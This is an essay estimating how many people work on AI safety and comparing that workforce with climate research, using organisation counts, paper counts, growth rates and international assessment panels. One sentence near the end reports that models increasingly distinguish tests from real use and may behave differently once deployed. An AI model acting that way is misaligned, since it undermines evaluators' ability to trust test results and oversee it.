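*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* divides its 1,100 FTE into about 600 in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work. In the comments, one reader compared these numbers with the FTE "related to addressing climate change" to suggest how "puny" they were. Another liked the idea of a comparison but objected to using a government definition of "green jobs", because "those are not research jobs".

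The choice matters because 39 million is more than a thousand times 35,000. There is a reasonable case for including green jobs. Research alone doesn't cut emissions, because people also have to replace coal plants, petrol cars and gas boilers. Much of the technology already exists, so a large part of the remaining work is building and installing it. The IEA estimates that a path to net-zero emissions by 2050 would need nearly 15 million more energy workers by 2035. A count of the labour society devotes to cutting emissions should include installers, even if they took the job for the pay.

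But the AI safety count includes its 600 technical people because they produce knowledge about how to make AI systems safe, whereas a solar installer mostly applies knowledge that other people produced. If an engineer finds a way to make solar cells 5% cheaper, manufacturers everywhere can eventually use it, while an additional installer adds only the panels they put up themselves.

The 1/N rule assumes diminishing returns, so N shouldn't include installers. Until suitable sites run short, a new installer can put up about as many panels in a workforce of a million as in one of ten thousand. Using N = 39 million would make anyone who joins climate work look almost useless. That would be wrong for an installer, and it would be a poor guide to a new researcher's impact, because researchers compete for unsolved problems with other researchers, not with installers.

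Many green jobs are also indirect effort, because customers want electricity, cars and lighting whether or not they care about the climate. The forum post counts only teams that work full time on technical AI safety or interpretability, and leaves out indirect effort. Its author accepts that this may miss many people who sometimes work on safety.

Many of the 500 non-technical people, however, don't do research. They include staff at the European AI Office, part of a government body, and at Pause AI, a campaign group. The objection that green jobs "are not research jobs" therefore doesn't settle the whole comparison. A comparison with all 1,100 people should include climate officials and campaigners. A comparison with the 600 technical people should leave them out but include engineers in energy R&D as well as climate scientists.

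Some green jobs do produce knowledge. Solar panels became cheaper partly because manufacturers learned from making so many, so an engineer who improves a production line may contribute as much as one in a laboratory. Such improvements can also reduce the number of workers needed. Renewable energy jobs grew by only 2.3% in 2024, a year of record installations, and IRENA and ILO attribute the slow growth partly to economies of scale and automation. Needing fewer workers per panel is good for the climate, but measuring effort by the number of green jobs would make it look like a slowdown.

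## How many people work on AI alignment?

Most estimates of how many people work on AI safety come from listing the field's organisations and guessing how many staff each has. In 2017, 80,000 Hours thought fewer than 100 people worldwide were working on AI safety. It now estimates a few thousand. Part of the increase is real growth, and part comes from including more kinds of work.

The most detailed count, from September 2025, gives 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTE). Of these, 600 are technical, and probably fewer than 400 of those work on alignment in the narrow sense. A count of people who publish conference papers on AI safety gives several thousand.

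### Estimates from 2020 to 2023

Gavin Leech, then a doctoral student, collected several partial lists of people in the field in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020). Since late 2018, 94 people had posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, and to his knowledge 37 of them worked full time. One review of the research published in 2019 covered about 110 researchers. A discussion group at 80,000 Hours had 400 members, almost all of them junior. The AI Watch database had 778 names, but many of those people were inactive or worked on other risks.

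Two years later Stephen McAleese listed the organisations in the field and estimated how many people did full-time safety research at each. His totals were about 300 FTE in technical research and 100 in non-technical work. He included only work meant to reduce existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or another permanent catastrophe.

At the time, 80,000 Hours put the whole field at 300 people, but in December 2022 it raised this to 400. In *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, Hilton (2023) attributes the change to a better estimate rather than new researchers. The earlier number had taken three to four hours to produce, and the new one about two days. He counted people working directly to reduce existential risk from AI, but not those still training for such work or engineers who build systems that safety researchers happen to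 use.

Hilton made three estimates. For the first, he went through the organisations in AI Watch and estimated the number of relevant staff at each. For the other two, he adjusted Leech's model of academic research and McAleese's 2022 count to fit his own definition.

| Starting point | Technical FTE (90% interval) | Governance and strategy FTE (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 (76 to 536) | 151 (51 to 359) |
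| Leech's model | 580 (125 to 1,848) | 100 (48 to 268) |
| McAleese's count | 267 (110 to 552) | 81 (36 to 193) |

He then took the geometric mean of the three numbers, which is the cube root of their product. For technical work this gives (196 × 580 × 267)^(1/3), or about 312. For governance it gives 107, and the total of 419 rounds to 400. An ordinary average would have given a total of 458, because the high number from Leech's model would have counted for more.

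Hilton's 90% interval for the total runs from 200 to 1,000. Even that may be too narrow, because all three estimates rely on one person's judgement about whose work is relevant. He also estimated that about 800 people worked in complementary roles, but that estimate is almost uninformative because its interval runs from 2 to 2,357.

### Where the 1,100 comes from

McAleese updated his count in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. He calls the number for each organisation "an intuitive guess" from public information. The largest entries on the technical list are below, along with OpenAI's, which is surprisingly small.

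| Organisation | Main category on the list | Technical FTE |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Evaluations | 50 |
| Anthropic | Interpretability | 40 |
| METR | Evaluations | 31 |
| Google DeepMind | Miscellaneous | 30 |
| Apart Research | Miscellaneous | 30 |
| Goodfire | Interpretability | 29 |
| OpenAI | Safety of language models | 15 |

The first six organisations on the list have 210 FTE between them, about a third of the total. More than half of all those listed have five FTE or fewer, and some are a single professor's research group or one independent researcher.

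The largest entries on the non-technical list are the European AI Office, with 50 FTE, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, with 40. The UK institute has another 25 on this list, and its American counterpart has 10. Counting both technical and non-technical staff, the European, UK and American government bodies make up about an eighth of the field.

The text and tables differ slightly, but not enough to matter. The text gives 629 technical FTE, or 604 without three groups that have closed. The table's rows also add up to 629, but its stated total is 645. That total is probably from an earlier version, since McAleese removed a duplicate entry for Apart Research after a reader pointed it out. For non-technical work, the text gives 49 organisations and 500 FTE, while the table has 45 organisations and 489 FTE.

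Wrong guesses about individual organisations matter more. One reader thought that Google DeepMind's safety team had over 40 people, compared with 30 on the list. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley put its technical staff at about 18, compared with 10 on the list. The list's figure of 25 non-technical FTE for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence may be too high, because a researcher there thought that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the most advanced AI. The rest covers AI ethics and other subjects.

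The list also includes few people at universities or in China. Academic groups have about 130 of the 604 technical FTE. The only technical group listed in China is Yaodong Yang's at Peking University, with 10 FTE. McAleese agreed with readers that his numbers measure the staff of AI safety organisations, which he uses as a proxy for the field.

Subtracting interpretability (122 FTE), evaluations (100), AI security (21) and forecasting (5) leaves a rough estimate of 356 technical FTE for alignment alone. Each organisation has only one category, so this removes all 40 people at Anthropic, some of whom surely work on alignment. Adding all of them back gives just under 400. The true number is probably lower, because these figures still include research on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) and programmes that mainly train or host other researchers.

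### Is 1,100 too low?

One reader noticed that McAleese had raised his estimates for past years. In 2022 he thought there had been fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, but his 2025 estimate for that year is more than 100. If each update adds groups that had existed for years, the latest one is presumably missing some too. From the size of past revisions, the reader inferred an undercount of 50 to 100%, which would put the true number of technical FTE at roughly 900 to 1,200.

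McAleese said he revised the figures because he had added organisations, which supports the reader's inference, and because he had changed how he estimated past staff. In 2022 he assumed that an organisation started with one person and grew steadily to its current size. In 2025 he assumed that it had always been its current size, so his model counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in every year since 2010. This change raises the estimates for past years without adding any missing groups. Another reader, who remembered the field in 2015, thought it had at most 30 people then, rather than the 50 or so in the new model, and McAleese agreed that 50 was too high. The revisions alone are therefore weak evidence for an undercount as large as 50 to 100%.

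The evidence is better for the large AI companies. Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson examined their staffing in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (March 2026). The companies declined to give her numbers, so she asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. According to the full column, which appeared in the Indian newspaper Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the firm identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. That is about 3% of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic had 119 of the 373.

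McAleese's lists have 105 FTE at these companies (85 technical and 20 in governance) and no entry for xAI. Replacing the 105 with Glass.ai's 373 would raise the total for the field from 1,100 to about 1,370.

Some of the difference comes from Glass.ai's wider definition, which included people who keep AI systems secure or prevent harm to users' mental health. Glass.ai also counted fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounty programmes, which reward people for reporting flaws. Hardly any of the bug bounty participants can be working on safety full time. On the other hand, a search of public profiles misses people who don't describe their work online.

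OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimates were too low, but none offered a better one. The companies have an interest in appearing to employ more safety staff. Anthropic also said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams, which could make a large difference to a count in FTE. If the roughly 10,600 employees whom Glass.ai didn't identify spent an average of 5% of their time on safety, they would add 530 FTE, more than all the specialists combined. The 5% is only an illustration, and outsiders can't check the actual share.

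Company reorganisations can also change a count suddenly. OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team in 2023 and dissolved it within a year. Anyone who continued the same research on another team would have been harder to find on a team page.

The 80,000 Hours estimate of "a few thousand" is consistent with this evidence, but it is a judgement about how many people the count of 1,100 misses, not another count. It also covers all major AI risks, so it is broader than Hilton's 400. The current article still gives 300 for 2022, although Hilton had revised that figure to 400. Using the older figure makes the growth to 1,100 look larger, a factor of 3.7 instead of 2.75.

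### How fast is the field growing?

Estimates of annual growth range from about 20% to over 100%, depending on what they measure.

McAleese's 2025 model estimates that technical FTE grows by 21% a year and the number of technical organisations by 24%. The FTE figure is probably too low, because the model assumes that organisations never change size, so all growth comes from new ones. His counts of 300 FTE in 2022 and 600 in 2025 imply growth of 26% a year, although part of that increase comes from a longer list of organisations. His 2022 model gave 28% and predicted 484 technical FTE for 2025, about 20% below his actual count.

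*AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), a post by an organiser of MATS, which trains safety researchers, gives a similar rate, 25% a year, for "deployed research talent". The term presumably means people who have moved from training into research jobs. The post offers little support for this number, and its author describes much of the content as "hot takes".

McAleese estimates that non-technical work grows by about 30% a year. This must be some kind of average, because he fitted a straight line to the data and a straight line has no constant percentage growth rate. Going from 100 FTE in 2022 to 500 in 2025 would require growth of over 70% a year. Governments did set up new AI institutes in those years, but the real rate is probably well below 70% because the 2025 list also includes broad policy organisations.

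If the whole field has continued to grow by 20 to 30% a year, the count of 1,100 would reach about 1,300 to 1,450 by October 2026. One reader compared McAleese's growth rate for technical safety research with data on research that makes AI more capable, which seemed to be growing by 30 to 40% a year. At 21% a year, a field becomes 2.6 times as large in five years, and at 35%, 4.5 times as large. Safety researchers would then be a shrinking share of all AI researchers, even as their number rose quickly.

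The literature on AI safety has grown faster than the organisations. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, found that research had increased significantly since 2015, and *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) dates the growth from 2016. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a research group at Georgetown University, found that the number of AI safety papers grew by 315% between 2017 and 2022, or about 33% a year, according to DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety*.

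The increase is much steeper at AI conferences. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of papers accepted at these conferences, found 34 on safety in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, which means the number doubled about once a year. The conferences also grew, but safety's share of accepted papers still rose from 0.5% to 6.4%.

The number of people can't have grown that fast. With five authors per paper, 34 papers have at most 170 authors, fewer than the 300 technical researchers McAleese counted two years later. In 2020, some safety researchers published on forums or their own websites, and many of them have probably started submitting papers to conferences since. Other researchers were already publishing at conferences and have moved into safety from neighbouring subjects. Academic attitudes have changed too. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says in Transformer's *The perils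 of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe".

### How many people publish on AI safety?

The calculation used for climate authors also works for AI safety. If each paper has five authors and each author contributes to two safety papers a year, 1,282 papers come from about 3,200 people. If each author contributes to only one, they come from about 6,400 people.

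Data on AI research as a whole suggest that the answer lies within this range. *Predicting Star Scientists in the Field of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports nearly 54,000 authors for just over 16,000 papers in 2019, or about 3.4 distinct authors per paper. At the same ratio, there would be roughly 4,300 safety authors in 2025. The ratio for safety papers may be higher if they have larger teams than AI papers had in 2019, or lower if their authors publish more often.

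The headcount of 3,200 to 6,400 people equals 1,600 to 3,200 FTE if the average author spends half their time on safety, or 800 to 1,600 FTE if they spend a quarter. Even 800 is higher than McAleese's 604 technical FTE, and it leaves out researchers at companies and government institutes who published nothing at these conferences that year.

Another estimate can be made from Georgetown's finding that about 2% of AI research between 2017 and 2022 was on safety. Leech estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI in 2020. If they spent 2% of their time on safety, that would be about 1,700 to 2,100 FTE, several times the 400 that Hilton found for January 2023. But Georgetown's definition of safety includes robustness, fairness and transparency as well as keeping AI under human control, so much of the research has nothing to do with existential risk.

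Universities do much of the work missed by counts of organisations. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted papers on generative AI from leading companies and universities between January 2020 and March 2025. It divided the credit for each joint paper among its authors' institutions, so that no paper counted twice. The universities produced 438 papers on safety and reliability, and the companies produced 255. Safety made up 20% of the companies' research and 14% of the universities', but the universities published more papers overall. The study includes Microsoft and the University of Washington, neither of which has an entry on McAleese's technical list.

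A paper count can't show how much of this research is relevant to alignment. *AI Safety for Everyone* found that a significant portion of the safety literature concerns safe reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error while keeping it from taking harmful actions. A method that stops a warehouse robot from hitting people while it learns is certainly safety research, but it is much less clear whether the method would help with an AI system that deliberately misleads its developers.

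### Leech's case for counting academics

Leech argued in 2020 that this kind of research makes AI safety less neglected than it seems. He wrote that people concerned about existential risk counted only their own community and so missed academics in neighbouring fields who were solving some of the same problems. Interpretability, for example, helps improve products and find faults in today's models, but it is also part of many proposals for aligning much more advanced systems.

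To estimate how much academics contribute, he multiplied the number of people in academic AI research by the share of their work that is relevant to alignment. He calculated the relevant share as

relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

where

- C is the share of AI research that aims to make systems more capable
- S is the share that aims at the safety of current systems
- CS is the share of capability research that also helps with the safety of current systems
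- SL is the share of research on current safety that also helps with aligning far more advanced AI.

Suppose, for illustration, that C is 90%, S is 5%, CS is 5% and SL is 10% (these are not Leech's numbers). The relevant share is then 0.95%, so a field of 90,000 academics contributes the equivalent of about 855 people. Leech also assumed that this academic work is 80% less effective per unit than research aimed directly at alignment, which reduces the 855 to about 170.

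SL appears in both halves of the formula, so the result is proportional to it. The 170 becomes about 510 if SL is 30%, and 17 if SL is 1%. The size of the academic contribution therefore depends mainly on how much research on current systems will help with future ones, which nobody can measure yet. Leech had little confidence in his particular estimates and was confident only that the contribution was notable.

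One reader gave about a 30% chance that Leech was roughly right, but thought that alignment "probably requires really focused attention" and that people working on other problems will rarely produce much that helps. The reader pointed out that Leech had listed nine relevant academic results from two decades, but considered two results from the safety community in 2019 alone more significant. Leech replied that the nine were just examples he had come across, so they don't show how many such results exist.

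Another reader compared the argument with saying that animal welfare isn't neglected because so many academics study animals. Some zoology helps answer questions about animal welfare, such as which species can suffer, but nobody would count every zoologist as working on it. This is a good reason not to add all 90,000 academics to the total, but Leech didn't propose that. His formula and 80% discount add only the part of their work that helps with AI safety. Even with that part included, he thought AI safety was still highly neglected relative to its importance.

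In 2024, a forum user called Vaipan asked how the old figure of 400 had changed. McAleese replied that the number of safety researchers in academia had probably grown faster than the number at new organisations connected to effective altruism. The rise in conference papers since then is consistent with his view, but it could also reflect a change in where people publish.

### Who should count?

Some counts would also include research on AI ethics, which covers harms such as discrimination and the misuse of personal data. *Whose Safety?* found 1,213 ethics papers at the conferences in 2025, almost as many as on safety. Under the same assumptions, the two fields together would have about 6,200 to 12,500 authors, or somewhat fewer if some people publish in both.

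Few people seem to work on both AI safety and AI ethics. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg, 2025) analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within one field or the other. A small number of authors provided most of the links between the two. The two communities also disagree about what alignment means. It therefore makes sense to treat them as separate fields when counting the people trying to prevent catastrophe, even though some of their methods overlap. A count of everyone trying to make AI trustworthy would include both.

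The results for different definitions are as follows.

| Who counts | Size | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| People working directly on existential risk from AI | 400 FTE | January 2023 | Hilton |
| Alignment researchers in the narrow sense | Under 400 FTE | September 2025 | Calculated from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* |
| Technical staff at safety organisations | 600 FTE | September 2025 | *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* |
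| Technical and non-technical staff at safety organisations | 1,100 FTE | September 2025 | *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* |
| People working on major AI risks | A few thousand people | After September 2025 | 80,000 Hours |
| Authors of conference papers on AI safety | 3,200 to 6,400 people | 2025 | Calculated from *Whose Safety?* |
| Authors of conference papers on AI safety or ethics | 6,200 to 12,500 people | 2025 | Calculated from *Whose Safety?* |
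| Authors of AI papers on any subject | 54,000 people | 2019 | *Predicting Star Scientists in the Field of Artificial Intelligence* |

Krueger objected to the narrower definitions when Hilton published his estimate. He thought emphasising how few people work "directly" on existential risk could do harm, especially if done carelessly. He argued that it encourages an us-versus-them attitude, slights the many researchers whose work is technically indistinguishable from that of the small group, and suggests that the small group knows which research will reduce the risk, when there is little agreement about that even among its members. More AI researchers were becoming concerned about the risk on their own, and he wanted the safety community to welcome them rather than imply that they didn't count.

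Most of this is about how to talk to other researchers, and using a number tactlessly doesn't make it inaccurate. But the point about indistinguishable work is also an objection to the count itself. Suppose two teams develop the same method for detecting when a model gives false answers, one because it worries about human extinction and the other because it wants a more reliable product. Hilton's definition would include the first team and probably exclude the second, although a newcomer to the subject would find the same problems already solved either way.

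Krueger suggested working out which kinds of research do most to reduce existential risk, and building agreement on this beyond the existing community. That would allow a count based on what people's work achieves instead of why they do it. It would also require reading the research, not just team pages.

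## How large is the gap when both fields are counted in the same way?

Climate researchers probably outnumber AI safety researchers by about twenty to one, though the true ratio could be three times higher or lower. The ratio is several times higher if engineers who develop clean energy count as climate researchers.

Each row of the table below uses roughly the same definition for both fields. The lowest ratio in a row is the low climate figure divided by the high AI figure, and the highest is the high climate figure divided by the low AI figure.

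| Who counts | Climate change | AI safety | Ratio | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core researchers (FTE) | 9,000 to 35,000, about 2021 | 600 to 1,200, September 2025 | 8 to 58 | Nobody has measured how much time climate authors spend on the subject |
| Core researchers and energy R&D engineers (FTE) | 49,000 to 235,000, about 2021 to 2024 | 600 to 1,200, September 2025 | 40 to 390 | The number of engineers is a guess |
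| Authors of papers in one year (people) | 35,000 (about 2021) to 180,000 (2024) | 3,200, 2025 | 11 to 55 | The searches for papers differ |
| All paid specialists | 59,000 to 285,000, about 2021 to 2024 | 1,100 to 3,000, from September 2025 | 20 to 260 | Most of the climate figure is guesswork |
| Experts who write the main international assessments (people) | 664, August 2025 | 34 to 73, 2026 | 9 to 20 | The size of a team depends on the report |

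### Researchers and authors

The climate figures for core researchers are based on the number of people who publish a paper with climate change in its title in a year. The low figure, about 9,000 FTE, assumes 35,000 people who spend a quarter of their time on the subject. The high figure, 35,000 FTE, assumes 70,000 people who spend half their time on it. For AI safety, the low figure of 600 is the number of technical staff in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, and the high figure of 1,200 allows for the largest undercount that one of its readers suggested. When readers listed organisations missing from his count, McAleese replied that he "never came across them" in his search.

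If 17,500 FTE work on climate change and 900 on AI safety, the ratio is about 19. This may be too high, because the climate figure includes academics who publish on the subject only occasionally, while McAleese's list leaves out most university researchers. If counting part-time academics raises the technical AI safety figure to 2,000 FTE, the ratio falls to about 9.

Energy engineers could also be counted, since they develop solutions as technical AI safety researchers do. Adding 40,000 to 200,000 of them raises the ratio to between 40 and 390. But the number of engineers is little more than a guess, and many of them would do the same work for commercial reasons. The AI count leaves out people who make chatbots more reliable for commercial reasons, so the top of this range applies a looser standard to climate than to AI.

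The ratio of authors needs fewer assumptions. If authors per paper and papers per author are the same in both fields, they cancel:

ratio of authors = climate papers / AI safety papers

There are about 11 times as many papers with climate change in the title (14,000) as safety papers at AI conferences (1,282). The ratio rises to about 55 if we count the estimated 71,000 papers that mention climate change in the title, abstract or keywords. Whether a typical paper has four authors or eight doesn't affect these ratios, as long as the number is the same in both fields.

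The two searches are still not equivalent. The climate searches cover thousands of journals, while the AI search covers only conferences and so misses safety papers in journals or on researchers' own websites. A stricter comparison would use selected publications on both sides. Carbon Brief lists how many studies each of its 22 climate journals has published since its launch. Dividing each total by the journal's age and adding the results gives about 2,200 studies a year, less than twice the 1,282 safety papers. This gap is misleadingly small, because conferences are a main outlet for AI research while these journals publish only a small part of climate research. A better test would run the same kind of title search for both subjects in one database and count the distinct authors, but nobody seems to have published one.

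### All paid specialists

The figures for paid specialists are the least reliable in the table. The climate figures combine core researchers, energy engineers and 10,000 to 40,000 government officials, and the high figure also includes 10,000 climate specialists in companies. Neither figure includes campaigners, because there is no usable total for them. On the AI side, 1,100 is McAleese's total for technical and non-technical staff, and 3,000 is one reading of 80,000 Hours' "a few thousand".

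Energy engineers account for most of the gap here too. Without them, the climate figure falls to between 19,000 and 85,000, and the ratio to between 6 and 77.

### Mixing the layers

Comparing different layers can produce almost any ratio. The International Energy Agency's figures imply about 39 million low-emissions energy jobs in 2024, while fewer than 400 FTE worked on alignment in the narrow sense in September 2025. That is a ratio of roughly 100,000, which is worth 10 points for neglectedness on the 80,000 Hours scale, whereas a ratio of 20 is worth 2.6.

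The opposite mistake makes AI safety look like the larger field. The IPCC appointed 664 people to write and edit its current reports, while AI safety organisations have the equivalent of 1,100 full-time staff. Comparing these figures would give 0.6 people in climate change for each person in AI safety. Similarly, the 54,000 people who published AI papers on any subject in 2019 outnumber the 35,000 who publish a paper with climate change in its title.

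There is no sound ratio for the widest layer, because nobody has counted the people whose jobs make AI systems safer as a by-product.

Comparing a headcount with full-time equivalents (FTE) causes a smaller error. Dividing 35,000 climate authors by 600 technical FTE gives 58, but if the authors spend half their time on climate change, the ratio in FTE is only 29.

### Who assesses AI for governments?

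Governments now have two international assessments of AI that resemble the IPCC's work on climate change. One is the *International AI Safety Report*, a series that began after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The other comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
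|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 664 authors and review editors (AR7) | 34 writers, including the chair (February 2026) | 40 members (appointed February 2026) |
| Support staff | About 50 (AR6) | 14 | 21 |
| Time between reports | Five to seven years | About one year | One year |
| Role of governments | Nominate authors, comment on drafts and approve summaries | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | Appoint the members through the General Assembly |

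The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) credits "over 100" experts, but most of them advised rather than wrote. Besides the 34 writers, who had full discretion over the content, it names 24 senior advisers, two advisers to the chair, and 32 countries and international organisations that nominated members of an advisory panel. If each nominated one person, that makes 92 people, and the rest are presumably outside reviewers. Dividing the IPCC's 664 authors by 100 would give a ratio below 7, but it would count advisers and reviewers for the AI report while leaving out the IPCC's own thousands of reviewers.

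Competition was much stronger for places on the UN panel than for places on the IPCC. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) required a public call for candidates, from whom the Secretary-General would recommend 40 for the Assembly to appoint. No more than two could share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff could not serve. The United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight* reports more than 2,600 candidates, so about 1.5% won a place, compared with 18% of the IPCC's nominees.

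Those 2,600 candidates are more than twice the 1,100 FTE that McAleese counted in AI safety, but most of them probably worked on other aspects of AI. The panel covers AI's benefits as well as its risks, including its uses in health, education and agriculture. Bengio and his co-writers have a narrower subject, the risks from the most capable systems. So neither group is a sample of AI safety researchers in the way that IPCC authors are an imperfect sample of climate researchers.

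The groups also overlap. Yoshua Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel, and Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf advise on the report and sit on the panel. Counting Bengio once, 73 people wrote the report or sit on the panel. The IPCC's 664 people are about 9 times that number and nearly 20 times the report's 34 writers.

The gap in support staff is much smaller. During AR6, the IPCC secretariat had 13 staff, and the units that supported the three working groups had about 37 more. The secretariat has since grown to 15, according to the IPCC. Bengio and colleagues name 14 people in their secretariat, nine at the UK AI Security Institute and five at Mila, a research institute in Quebec. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) names 21, many of whom work for other UN bodies and probably support the panel only part-time.

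The IPCC has less than twice as many support staff as the two AI assessments together. During AR6 it had about one staff member for every 15 authors, while the AI assessments have about one for every two. Any assessment needs somebody to arrange meetings, edit drafts and handle reviewers' comments, however few authors it has. The ratio of IPCC authors to AI assessment authors reflects how each body organises its work more than the size of the field behind it.

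The AI assessments are also much quicker. The UN panel first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report in July, after one three-day in-person meeting and over 60 online meetings. The report lists 386 references, compared with 82,523 in the IPCC's sixth-cycle reports. A quick report can keep up with AI better than one that takes years, but forty people cannot check nearly as much research in three months as the IPCC does in a full cycle.

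Tony Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (June 2026), he explains that the IPCC's long cycles allow extensive review of its drafts. The UN's AI panel can also publish short briefs between annual reports, and these receive less scientific scrutiny.

Countries disagreed about how independent the panel should be from governments. Developing countries wanted governments to give it some guidance on administration and governance, but richer countries opposed any channel for political influence. Both sides wanted to keep technology companies from influencing it. Oweke doubts that this will work, because four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies.

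### How long would AI safety take to catch up?

If 1,100 people work on AI safety and their number grows by 25% a year, the field reaches 20,000 in 13 years. That target is close to the middle estimate for core climate researchers, 17,500 FTE. For a starting size S, a target T and an annual growth rate g, the number of years is

years = ln(T / S) / ln(1 + g)

T / S is about 18.2, so the field would take 2.90 / 0.223, or 13.0 years, to reach 20,000. Starting from September 2025, it would get there in late 2038. Other starting sizes and growth rates give the following numbers of years.

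| Starting size | 20% a year | 25% a year | 30% a year | 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 (technical staff only) | 19.2 | 15.7 | 13.4 | 10.4 |
| 1,100 (all staff at safety organisations) | 15.9 | 13.0 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| 3,000 (one reading of "a few thousand") | 10.4 | 8.5 | 7.2 | 5.6 |

Over such a long period, the growth rate affects the catch-up date more than the starting number does. A field that grows by 25% a year doubles in 3.1 years, so if McAleese missed half of the people in AI safety, the field would catch up 3.1 years sooner. Starting from 1,100 people, it would catch up nearly five years sooner if it grew by 30% a year instead of 20%.

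The 40% column matches the apparent annual growth from 400 FTE in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, but some of that increase came from a longer list of organisations. Few fields sustain even 25% annual growth for 13 years. In the last of those years, AI safety would have to add about 4,000 people, more than three times as many as McAleese found in the whole field.

The calculation also assumes that the number of climate researchers stays constant. If it grows by 5% a year, AI safety would take 16.6 years to catch up. If it grows by 10% a year, as the number of climate papers has, AI safety would take almost 23 years, and each field would then have about 174,000 people. The number of researchers probably grows more slowly than the number of papers, so 5% is more plausible.

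AI itself is changing much faster. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that pace, task length would double five to nine times in the time a safety field growing 25% a year takes to double once. If the most serious risks arrive within a few years, it matters little whether AI safety would match climate research in 2038.

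### What size does a field need?

Matching the size of climate science is a doubtful goal, because the number of climate scientists doesn't show how many people alignment requires. One commenter on McAleese's 2025 post looked instead at scientific and engineering projects with a definite aim. The commenter's figures came from ChatGPT with web search, so they need checking.

| Project | Figure in the debate | How well it holds up |
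|---|---|---|
| Apollo, the American programme that landed people on the Moon | 400,000 FTE | Matches NASA's usual figure for the peak, when most of the people worked for contractors |
| Human Genome Project | 3,000 researchers at 20 centres | Close to the more than 2,800 researchers who shared credit for the finished sequence in 2004 |
| CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva | 3,000 researchers on site and 15,000 collaborators | Roughly the right scale, but CERN's own staff are mostly engineers, technicians and administrators, and most of its physicists work for universities |
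| ITER fusion reactor | 2,000 engineers and scientists, 5,000 FTE in total | No support beyond the chatbot |
| Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine | 2,000 researchers and 3,000 FTE in manufacturing and logistics | No support beyond the chatbot |

These figures measure different things. Apollo's 400,000 is the number of people at its peak, while the genome project's total covers everyone who took part over 13 years, which can greatly overstate how many worked on it at once. If we assume that its 2,800 researchers stayed for an average of four years each, only about 860 worked on it at any one time, fewer than the 1,100 FTE in AI safety. The number of CERN collaborators also overstates its full-time workforce, because many of them teach or work on other experiments too.

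The commenter concluded that "a few thousand talented and focused people" can make progress on a major technical problem, and gave as an extreme case Isaac Newton's law of gravitation, which one person worked out. Another reader accepted that a few thousand might be enough for AI safety, but thought having too few people would be much worse than having too many. This reader added that the field could already be using its resources much faster.

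The list is a weak basis for estimating how many people AI safety needs. Apart from ITER, which is unfinished, it consists of successes, and a sound estimate would also have to consider projects that employed thousands and failed. The figures also exclude the people who did the groundwork. The vaccine took less than a year to develop in 2020 partly because other scientists had spent decades learning how to use messenger RNA. Counting those scientists would raise the vaccine's total well above 5,000 people.

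More importantly, most of these teams knew roughly what they had to build. Apollo's engineers solved many hard problems, but they understood the physics of getting to the Moon and could divide the work into engines, computers, spacesuits and so on. The genome project's scientists began with a working method for reading DNA and knew there were about three billion letters to read. They improved the method along the way, but managers could still compare the letters finished with the letters left and judge how many more machines and people they needed.

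AI alignment has no agreed design to divide up in this way. The UN panel concludes that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are "lacking". Progress is also hard to measure. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a system that behaves well in a test may behave differently afterwards. A manager who hired 1,000 more people would have trouble dividing the problem among them or judging how much of it remained.

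For an open problem, the number of different approaches may matter more than the number of people. If each of 100 research groups has an independent 1% chance of finding a solution, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. With 200 groups, it rises to 87%. But if all the new groups try ideas that the first 100 are already trying, the chance hardly rises. So a field of 1,000 people with many distinct ideas could do better than a field of 5,000 people working on the same few ideas.

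Some work on AI safety is closer to the genome project. Testing a new model for a known list of dangerous abilities is a large job that people can divide up, so a larger staff can test more models or test each one more thoroughly. Comparisons with big projects are more useful for this kind of work than for the search for a way to control a much more capable system. Even for testing, though, the right number of staff depends on how many models companies release and how long each test takes, not on how many people worked on Apollo.

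## Is a count of people a better measure of neglect than a sum of money?

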